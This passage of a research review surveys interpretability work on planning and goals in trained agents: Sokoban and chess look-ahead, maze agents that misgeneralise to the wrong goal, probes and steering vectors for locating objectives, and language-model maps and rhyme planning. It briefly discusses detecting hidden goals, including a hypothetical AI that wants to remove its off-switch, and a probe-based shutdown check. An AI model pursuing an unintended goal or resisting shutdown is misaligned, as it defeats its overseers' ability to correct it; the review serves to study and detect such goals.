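This complicates the paper's claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that counts as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The agent clearly searches in the broad sense, but the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels resemble a value function, since targets send positive values along a path and obstacles send negative ones. But the 2024 study looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. It concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The two papers agree on most of the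 facts and disagree largely about how explicit an objective has to be.

The clearest trace of a goal is a group of eight channels that mostly mark the target squares. Even these are closer to perception than to motivation, because the targets are visible on the board. The agent's tendency to put boxes on them comes from the weights that start paths at those squares. An engineer could test whether the agent can be retargeted by marking an ordinary floor square in these channels and seeing whether the agent moves a box onto it.

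### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

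The network scores each possible move using only its final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed from the design of this output stage that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved, so they looked for them there.

The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, each with one best line of play. The third move, counting both players' turns, is the player's response to the opponent's reply. The researchers slightly changed each position to make the best first move worse, then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. This technique, called activation patching, shows which squares hold information that the network's output depends on.

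Apart from the changed square and the landing square of the first move, only the landing square of the third move stood out. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the other 61 squares averaged 0.55.

The network also has to get this information to the first move. Transformers move information between tokens with attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often connects the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set this single connection to zero. In over 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

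Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Together these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult tactical positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary play. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

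### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes performed worse on more distant moves, and the seventh move seemed to be near the network's limit. The same attention head in layer 12 also helped with later moves, so the network reuses at least some of its components.

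But Cruz also found that look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position. That head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to another square. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The head matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while a neighbouring head matters more in positions that don't. Look-ahead therefore seems to be a set of related mechanisms for different situations rather than one general procedure.

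Cruz then collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each leading to a different line of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if Leela weighs several options, so this result is closer than the earlier ones to evidence of search in the narrow sense. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

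### A plan the network doesn't follow

A network may not follow a plan that researchers find inside it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move ranked first at each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" that also met their criteria for studying look-ahead, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

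The look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move was unusually important, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Leela has a separate output that predicts the result of the game. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move Leela chose. An engineer who read the look-ahead or this prediction would wrongly expect Leela to play the winning move.

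Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play. Most of the winning moves begin a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. When the researchers edited a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

That makes their explanation plausible, but the edited network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before, so the edit didn't only uncover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so making Leela more aggressive would help with some of them anyway. Nobody knows how Leela represents safety internally, so the measure of safety came from another chess program, Stockfish, and the variables here clearly belong to the observer's description.

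### Tracing moves without naming them first

All of these chess studies began by choosing what to look for. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead broke down a newer Leela network into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method needs no labels for moves or plans, and the researchers interpreted the features afterwards. One feature, for example, is active on squares that the player's bishop can reach.

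For any candidate move, they switched off features one at a time to find those that most affected its probability. Across positions, the network's two most probable moves shared on average only about 7% of their most important features. The overlap was 1.6% when one move was much more probable than the other and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. So Leela seems to assess different moves largely in parallel, with mostly separate features for each.

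In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture it ranked higher. The researchers traced part of the problem to a feature that marks a pawn near White's own king. When they switched it off, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. The pawn is irrelevant to the checkmate, but the network apparently gave too much weight to the defence it was part of.

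This method requires fewer assumptions than probing for future moves, but its results are still organised by square. Features are active on particular squares because each square is a token in the network. In the later layers, the most important features are also concentrated on a move's starting and landing squares, because the output stage uses only those two squares to score the move.

### How much the board supplies

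In both games, designers gave the network a separate place to store information about each square. The Sokoban agent has a memory position for each one, and Leela has a token. Training still determined what was stored there, and it could have mixed the four directions together in the Sokoban agent's channels, but the division into squares was built in. These experiments are good evidence that networks will use separate variables when the architecture provides them, and much weaker evidence that agents divide up the world without such help.

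The plans also describe future actions more than future states. The Sokoban probes show which way a box will go, and the chess probe predicts a move, but neither shows the whole board several moves later. An observer can work out that position from the plan and the rules of the game. In an environment with unknown rules, the observer might learn little from the same plan about where the agent will end up.

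However, an observer who knows the rules can infer a goal from a plan, even if nobody has found that goal inside the network. Someone who followed the Sokoban agent's arrows through many levels would see that they nearly always take boxes to targets. The agent wouldn't have to act, since Bush and colleagues decoded plans in levels from which they had removed the agent.

Goals inferred from plans can be just as ambiguous as goals inferred from behaviour. In the images used to train one version of the agent, every target is pink, so its plans in those levels don't show whether it pursues targets or pink squares. But reading plans makes it quicker and safer to test this with other colours, because the observer can see which one the agent plans to pursue before it moves.

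### Choosing the variables without help

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover the findings of the Sokoban study. They gave teams of agents the trained network and asked whether it forms plans, without providing the original results or web access. They divided the original findings into 11 parts, and agents in their research environment, Station, recovered an average of 8.33 (75.8%).

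The agents generally found suitable things to probe for, but they were worse at changing the network's behaviour and didn't discover that it plans from both ends. Other systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Judging by their records, they seem to have chosen unsuitable things to probe for early on, which held back their later work. The agents' models might have been trained on the original study, but the other systems used some of the same models and still did badly, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the agents' results.

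This adds practical evidence that plan detection depends on the observer's choice of variables. It also suggests that AI systems can choose those variables well in a setting where the squares are obvious candidates.

### Reading plans where there is no grid

Besides giving an observer a convenient list of questions, a grid allows much smaller probes. In the Sokoban agent, a probe for box directions needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, because the same probe works at every square. If the observer didn't know which part of the memory belonged to which square, each square would need its own probe that read all 64 × 32 = 2,048 numbers in the layer, for a total of 2,048 × 5 × 64 = 655,360 weights. These probes would need far more data and could more easily pick up coincidences. The observer also wouldn't know where to make an edit.

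A probe could instead predict events rather than places. For an agent that explores a building, it could predict whether the agent will pick up a key or open a certain door in the next 20 steps. As in Sokoban, the agent's later behaviour would provide the correct answers. The observer would still have to think of the right events, and the probe would miss a plan that involved different ones.

Methods that find features without labels could reduce this problem, but someone has to work out what the features mean. Lin and colleagues could check many of their features with exact rules, such as whether a feature is active only on squares that a bishop can reach, but few environments allow such precise checks.

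An agent might also build its own map. Li and colleagues mention evidence that navigation agents without an explicit world model develop map-like representations. If so, an observer could first find the map and then look for a plan on it. This would work only if the map could be separated from the agent's other knowledge. In Sokoban, by contrast, the architecture aligns the agent's internal layout with the board from the start.

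The existing experiments can't show how much the grid matters. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Both games take place on grids, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A useful experiment would shuffle the squares of every Sokoban board in the same way and train a network whose memory has no spatial layout. The game would keep the same rules and separate variables, but the network would have to learn which squares are neighbours. Still finding a separate plan for each square would be much better evidence that agents learn to factor the world because it helps them plan.

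## Goal locations inside maze agents

The Sokoban agent pursued what its designers rewarded, so its plans revealed little unexpected about its goal. A family of maze-solving networks is more informative because some of them pursue something other than what they were rewarded for.

The agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese in a randomly generated maze with exactly one route between any two squares. It sees the whole maze as a small colour image and gets a reward only for reaching the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* traces the idea for the experiment to Evan Hubinger, who suggested in 2019 that training could link the reward to a location. If the cheese is always in one place, "reach the cheese" and "reach that place" earn the same reward.

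Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then put the cheese somewhere else. The agent ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at the top right. The larger the region, the more likely an agent was to find cheese placed elsewhere in the maze, but the agents still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. The resulting networks are a good test for goal detection because they share an architecture but differ in what they pursue, and researchers know roughly what a working method should find.

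Different parts of one agent can also point to different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a platform game, always putting a coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. The agent had a critic, which estimated future reward, and an actor, which chose the moves. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic's values would have expected the agent to stop there.

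### Channels that follow the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, trained on mazes with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region. They ran it in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

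Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, much as shard theory would predict.

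The straight-line distance to the cheese matters to that suggestion because an efficient planner would consider only the number of steps. But leaving this distance out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and in four of the 13 networks the researchers compared, its estimated effect was zero or in the wrong direction. The choice depends on the maze, but a single goal weighted toward both the cheese and the corner could produce a similar pattern.

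About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found by eye that 11 of these channels were active at its location. To check that the network used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time if the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time if the cheese was in the same place. The second figure would be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they evidently also carry other information about the maze.

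### A decoy inside the network

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a position of their choice. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored each edit by the probabilities p of the moves along the direct route to the chosen square:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps. The average score across all squares in 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11.

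These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates. On a ten-step route with a score of 0.647, the chance that the mouse reaches the end without a wrong or idle move is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. With a score of 0.695, it is about 2.6%. The mouse can hesitate and still arrive, so its real success rate is probably much higher, but the score doesn't measure it.

The edits worked less well for squares further from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more reliably than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

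They also made a "cheese vector" by recording the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a set of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image.

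This suggests that the edits change where the network registers cheese, or whether it registers any, but not its tendency to approach cheese. To retarget the mouse in Wentworth's sense, an engineer would have to make it pursue something else, such as a red gem, wherever the gem was. The decoy gives an engineer partial control over where this mouse goes, but it would probably have little effect on a network that had never learned to approach cheese.

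### Probing for an objective

In 2023, two other researchers tried to develop a more general method, using networks from the same family. They defined an agent's objective as the criterion its internal action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to the target outcome. A thermostat's objective, for example, is its stored ideal temperature. The mechanism can be a search, a set of heuristics or a mixture, so the definition covers more systems than Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

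The researchers reasoned that a mouse can't choose the right turn in a new maze without information about where its target is. Some activations must therefore vary with the target's location, but they need not vary with the location of an irrelevant object. The researchers expected to find the objective in the middle and later layers, since the early ones mostly process the image.

To test this, they trained probes on a network that pursued cheese, one that headed for the top-right corner, and an untrained one with random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes for the cheese's location did better on the cheese-seeking network than on the other two. When the maze also contained a red gem, the probes for the cheese and the mouse did fairly well on the cheese-seeking network, but the probe for the gem did only about as well as it did on the random network.

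The gem was harder than the cheese to locate even in the input image, which could explain part of the difference. But the mouse was harder still, and probes located it easily in the later layers. The comparison with the random network was also necessary, because probes for cheese did better than chance even there. Its layers pass on much of the image, so a moderately good score alone is weak evidence of what a network pursues.

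The researchers first treated probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A commenter pointed out that this was wrong, and they accepted the correction. Processing an image can't add information about what was in it, so

I(cheese; activations) ≤ I(cheese; image)

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 64 squares. The image of the maze then contains log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information about the cheese's location, and no layer of the network can contain more. A random network that scrambled the image without losing information would also contain all 6 bits. By this measure, no layer would be a better place to look for the mouse's objective than the image itself.

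Probes measure usable information, which is how much a simple function can extract. A high score in a late layer means that the goal's location is still easy to extract there. This is some evidence that the network uses the location, provided that probes score lower on untrained networks.

### Which of the tracked things is the target?

The mouse's own location also scored well, although it isn't the mouse's goal. Any fact that helps an agent choose its next move can score well on this test, whether it concerns the destination, an obstacle or the agent itself. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't yet distinguish a goal from other information the agent uses to choose actions.

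They avoided the problem by starting with a list of possible targets. Their proposed safety check compares the score for the target the designers intended, such as cheese, with the score for one they fear, such as a red gem, and shuts the system down if the feared target scores higher. The check is useful only if the agent's real target is on the list.

That can fail even in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned to pursue yellow things. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and reached a narrower explanation, that the agents had learned to detect the target through a single, arbitrarily chosen colour channel of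 the image.

Yellow objects have high red and green values, while red objects have only a high red value. An agent that looked for green would therefore choose the yellow gem without representing either yellow or lines. An observer who had listed "yellow things" and "lines" as possible goals would pick "yellow things" and predict this choice correctly, but would be surprised when the agent went for something green.

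The method also can't distinguish approach from avoidance. A mouse that avoided cheese would need to track its location just as much as one that pursued it, so the probes could give identical scores. An intervention can show which the mouse does. When Mini and colleagues activated a cheese channel at a location without cheese, their mouse moved towards that location, so cheese evidently attracts it. But they could do this only because they already knew which channels to edit.

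### A goal with nothing to track

For the simplest goal in the family, "go to the top-right corner", the researchers probed for the corner's location and found that every network encoded it. They concluded that their method couldn't detect such an objective.

A probe learns from variation. The cheese moves from maze to maze, so activations that track it have to change too. But the corner is in the same place in every maze of a given size. A probe can therefore ignore the network and always give the same answer:

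predicted location = 0 × activations + location of the corner

It would be right every time on any network, including a random one. In mazes of different sizes, the corner's position in the image can change, but the walls show the maze's size, and even an untrained network passes on much of the image. Either way, a high score doesn't distinguish an agent that heads for the corner from one that doesn't.

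These agents differ in their weights. A cheese-seeking network has to combine the positions of the mouse and the cheese, both of which change. A corner-seeking network can have the destination built into the rule that turns the mouse's position and the walls into a move, as the corridor agent did with "go right". The corner still determines where the agent goes, but a constant contains no information about anything that varies, so a more powerful probe would have the same problem.

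The tendency to approach cheese is also fixed in the weights, but it leaves a trace because the cheese moves around. The two researchers gave the example of an AI that wants to remove its off-switch. It would probably have to track where the switch was and how people guarded it, and a probe might detect that. A permanent goal about something that never changed during training would be much harder to find this way.

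One solution is to vary the feature that was constant. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a higher square at the top right, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so, so the vector wasn't a simple control for how strongly the mouse pursued the goal. They also had to suspect that the corner mattered before they could test it this way.

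Behavioural tests were quicker than probes here, and they separated two goals that the probes could not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) took the cheese out of a maze, and the network still moved up with a probability of over 80%. This fitted both "go up" and "go to the top-right corner", so they tried a maze in which the mouse could go up or take a step to the left that brought it closer to the corner. It chose left with a probability of 96%, which fits "go to the top-right corner" better than "go up".

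### Steering a choice that leaves no contrast

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, had similar difficulty changing an agent's preference. Their agent could reach its destination by an upper or a lower route, and took the upper one 43% of the time. They first tried a standard method that resembles the cheese vector. It averages the activations from runs along each route, subtracts one average from the other and adds the difference to the network. The agent then took the upper route 41% of the time, so the method essentially failed.

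At the fork, the agent sees the same thing whichever way it is about to go. Its network has no memory, so its activations h are also the same, and the contrast is h − h = 0. The activations differ further along the two routes, but those differences reflect where the agent already is and don't control its earlier choice of route. The cheese vector avoided this problem because the researchers could add cheese to the image or remove it.

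Poupart and colleagues' own method starts from the choice and works backwards. It gives each run a score for taking the desired route, calculates how the activations would have to change to make each move more likely, and averages these changes:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | o)

Here o is what the agent sees, a is the move it makes, and π(a | o) is the probability of that move. G is the score from that point on, and b is a baseline. ∇ is the direction of change in the activations that raises the log probability fastest. Adding v to the activations raised the use of the upper route to 82%, even when the researchers had only one example of each route.

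This method requires no list of variables and no account of what the activations represent, but it doesn't reveal what the agent pursued beforehand. An engineer could use it to push the mouse towards cheese without learning that it had been seeking the corner. The engineer would also have to repeat the calculation for each new preference, whereas with a readable goal input they could set a new target directly.

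Editing activations without considering what they represent can also do damage. *Latent Activation Editing (2025)* describes edits that help small flying robots avoid collisions. The edits had to preserve activations representing each robot's own motion, because otherwise the robots attempted manoeuvres they couldn't physically perform. So even an engineer who only wants to change behaviour may need to know which activations to leave alone.

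Looking for the goal in the weights has been less successful. *Trying to isolate objectives*, by one of the two researchers behind the probe experiments, describes training an agent on one reward for a long time and then on another in the same environment. The hope was that the second round would mainly change the agent's goal, since it already understood the environment. Subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original weights might then make the agent avoid the second reward. It didn't, even after some retraining to repair the damage. The second round had probably changed the agent's policy along with any goal, and reversing a change in weights doesn't necessarily reverse its effect.

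A different experiment gives a little more hope. A researcher trained a small agent to collect purple keys, then blue keys, repeatedly switching between the two. At first, the agent needed more than one training period to learn either colour, but eventually it did well on each by the end of a single period. Some shared skill must have survived the switches, and the colour preference might be a small, replaceable part of the network. The researcher had not yet looked for that part.

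### Mazes written as text

Finding the goal is trivial for some maze solvers because the prompt states it. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each prompt lists which squares connect, then the start and the target, and the model writes out a path. Anyone can redirect the model by changing the target in the prompt, so the researchers looked for the model's internal map of the maze rather than its goal.

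Linear probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from the best model's activations at a single token. A smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, had no clear map of this kind. In mazes with forks, the smaller model's paths still ended at the target 94.5% of the time, but only 37.5% avoided crossing walls. For the best model, these figures were 99.2% and 84.0%. A network can therefore use its target reliably while representing the surrounding maze poorly, or at least in a way that linear probes can't read.

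In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) went on to edit the map. Like Lin and colleagues with the chess network, they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. In one model, each connection between neighbouring squares had its own feature. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the model plan a path through the wall. Switching features off was less effective.

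A second model used two features for each connection, one specific to that connection and one that all connections shared. Spies and colleagues think earlier attempts to edit such maps with linear probes failed because a probe gives a single direction, which would alter the shared feature as well. Even with the right feature, switching on a connection in this model worked only 35% of the time.

These edits changed the route but not the destination, so the models can evidently combine a new map with an old target. But the prompt already lists the target separately from the connections, which makes this much easier than it would be for an agent that learned its goal in training. The research aims to find and retarget the search process, according to *Understanding Search in Transformers*, a page about the same line of work, but the published experiments have so far found only the map. Larger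 models may be harder to edit, since Arghal and colleagues couldn't easily steer a language model in a grid by changing its representation of the agent's or goal's position in a single layer.

### How much of the maze an observer has to decode

Mini and colleagues needed channels in which the cheese's position was largely separate from everything else. They never decoded the walls or worked out how their network chooses a route, and the other 117 channels could have been in any format. So this kind of detection requires only the weak form of factoring, and only for the variable that the goal concerns.

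This kind of edit requires the network to represent the cheese's position separately from the mouse's, because in an atomic code, moving the cheese would take a different edit for every position of the mouse. The convolutional architecture also helped, because each channel is laid out like the maze, as in the Sokoban agent. The researchers could therefore recognise the cheese by eye and knew where to put a false one.

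Predicting more of the agent's behaviour requires decoding more information from its network. Knowing that the network tracks the cheese isn't enough to predict whether the agent at a fork will turn towards the cheese or the corner, because that choice depends on several distances. Predicting the whole route also requires knowing where the walls are.

Langosco and colleagues discovered by moving the cheese that the agent always heads for the corner. The agent doesn't need a separate variable for that location to pursue it reliably, so even the weak form of the claim is too strong here.

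## Beliefs, plans and goals inside language agents

The maze and Sokoban networks have a built-in layout that matches their surroundings, but a language agent receives its surroundings as a string of tokens. No part of its architecture corresponds to a square, a key or a door, so any map inside it must come from training.

### A map decoded one square at a time

Arghal and colleagues looked for such a map in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that sometimes fetched a useless key. The grids it navigated ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one move at a time. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change its performance, so it evidently wasn't relying on a habit such as moving up and to the right.

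The researchers recorded its activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any information there about the grid must have come from earlier tokens. Their probe takes the coordinates of one square at a time, so they ran it on every square to produce a complete map.

On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% at best, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred. The better probe identified 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its most confident predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

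The share of correct squares is hard to interpret because most squares are easy to guess. The sample grids have walls all round the edge. In an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls, answering "wall" for every edge square and "open" for all the others would get 119 of the 121 squares right. The probe did worse than that, probably in part because the researchers trained it on equal numbers of each type of square, which made it label too many squares as agents or goals. The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence because they are much harder to guess. If the goal could be anywhere inside the walls of a 15-by-15 grid, always guessing the centre would be wrong by about 6.5 steps on average. So the model still has approximate information about both positions at the end of the prompt.

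### What the probe adds

The model need not store that information as a map. The probe is queried about particular squares, such as column 3, row 5, so its answers are divided into squares however the model stores its knowledge. The probe's hidden layer can also compute facts that the model doesn't represent. If the activations record only where the agent is and that the goal is four squares to its right, the probe could work out the goal's column and label the correct square, even though no part of the model represents that column.

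Arghal and colleagues take the linear probe's low score as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But their linear probe would struggle even if the model had a perfectly clean variable for the goal's row and another for its column. Its score for "the goal is at (x, y)" has the form

score = w · h + ax + by + c

where h is the activation and the other letters are fixed weights. Moving the goal changes h, which raises or lowers the score by the same amount on every square. The score can't form a peak that follows the goal around the grid.

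Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained both types of probe to predict the number of steps from the agent to the goal, which involves no coordinates. The linear probe was wrong by 3.4 steps on average and the non-linear one by 3.2, so the large gap between them almost disappeared. Training a linear probe to predict the goal's row and column directly would be a fairer test of the map.

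The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% after the model had finished reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had reorganised its representations around the next move. It may also have had little need to keep a map, because it could still refer to the grid in the prompt. Hiding parts of the grid would test the model's memory better. The researchers tried this but gave up because GPT-OSS-20B kept backtracking and walking into known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time. Much stronger models are now available, so the experiment may be worth repeating.

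### Do the agent's moves follow the decoded map?

A decoded map could help show whether a mistake comes from a false belief, bad planning or a different goal, which behaviour alone can't settle. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that false or vague beliefs explain many of the agent's failures.

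Some of this agreement is due to chance. In an open grid with the goal somewhere above and to the right, moving up and moving right are both optimal. Even if a map put the agent and goal in random places, almost half of all moves would be optimal on it. Agreement for mistakes was 88.4%, far above chance, in the most open grids where the agent made any. In mazes, where only one move is optimal, it was 37.4%. Choosing at random among four directions would agree a quarter of the time, but choosing at random between the two open directions in a corridor would agree half the time. The evidence that false beliefs explain mistakes is therefore good in open grids but weak in mazes, where the agent made most of its mistakes.

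The real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. On average, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid. Among moves that looked like mistakes on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were correct on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. Many errors in the decoded maps must therefore come from the probe rather than the agent's beliefs. An observer who used such a map to attribute a particular mistake to a false belief could easily be wrong.

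Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for the maps' imprecision by considering up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal. More of the agent's moves then counted as optimal on the maps than on the real grid. But adding positions can only increase the number of moves that count as optimal, so this improvement is weak evidence that the agent considers several possibilities when it plans.

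They also tested whether the model used the information at these tokens. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them in every layer at once did, but only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. In a control where both grids required the same move, the model still made that move in all 144 runs.

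The successful edits are less informative than they seem, because replacing every layer's activations at the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as replacing the grid in the prompt. The failed edits don't show that the model ignores the information, because later layers could have recovered the original position from other tokens. Nobody has yet moved the goal on this model's internal map and seen the agent head for the new location, as researchers did with the mouse and its cheese.

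### Reading the next few moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use earlier predictions to make later ones. From activations recorded after the agent had reasoned, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning. For longer sequences, the pre-reasoning activations worked better, and the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases.

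Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and all five right 0.1% of the time. But a decoder given only the general direction of the goal would do much better. If the goal is above and to the right in an open grid, choosing at random between "up" and "right" at each step would match all five moves 1 time in 32, or 3.1%. So the 7.3% suggests some information about the route, but not much.

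The model might also have had no five-step plan to find. The correct answers came from the moves it later made, and it reconsidered the grid before each one. A stored plan is more useful to a network that has to carry its plan from step to step, like the Sokoban agent.

### Planning towards a word

A language model can plan even though it has no space to move through. To finish a rhyming couplet, it has to end the second line with a word that both rhymes and makes sense. It could improvise until it reaches the last word, or choose that word first and write the line to lead up to it.

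In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model using a more readable substitute network that breaks its calculations into features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

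They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time, even when that word didn't rhyme. But in about half of the poems they studied, they found no features for a planned word. Either the model hadn't planned or their substitute network had missed the plan.

This is retargeting on a small scale. The researchers changed the target, and the model found a new way to reach it. For this to work, the planned word had to be separable from the rest of the model's knowledge, but the model didn't need a factored description of any situation. The larger task of completing a poem stayed the same, and the planned word was only a subgoal that lasted for one line.

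Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method to look for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference at one token near the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it ended in the original rhyme without the intervention.

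That result alone doesn't prove planning. In most of the models, the edit worked only when applied at the last word of the first line. A model that improvised would look back at that word when it needed a rhyme, so the edit would change its choice even without a plan. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model supply a new final word. Even without the first line, the model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the second line must already have been leading toward that rhyme. The result also held for lines that the model had written under the edit.

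They found a similar effect in answers to questions. When an edit pushed a model from "eye" towards "heart", the model wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. But the mechanisms appear to differ. In the model Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect in the four couplets the researchers examined, but the heads that carry rhymes contributed little to answering questions. Such a model may have several narrow planning mechanisms instead of a general search, which would fit the sceptics' account of task-specific rules.

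Decoding a planned rhyme is also easier than showing that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger ones. When they swapped activations there, they found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on them. Similarly, Maar and colleagues could reliably change the rhyme by intervening at the line break only in that model and Gemma 2 9B. The other models presumably get the rhyme from somewhere else, so editing the copy that is easiest to decode would not change it.

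### Searching for a planted goal

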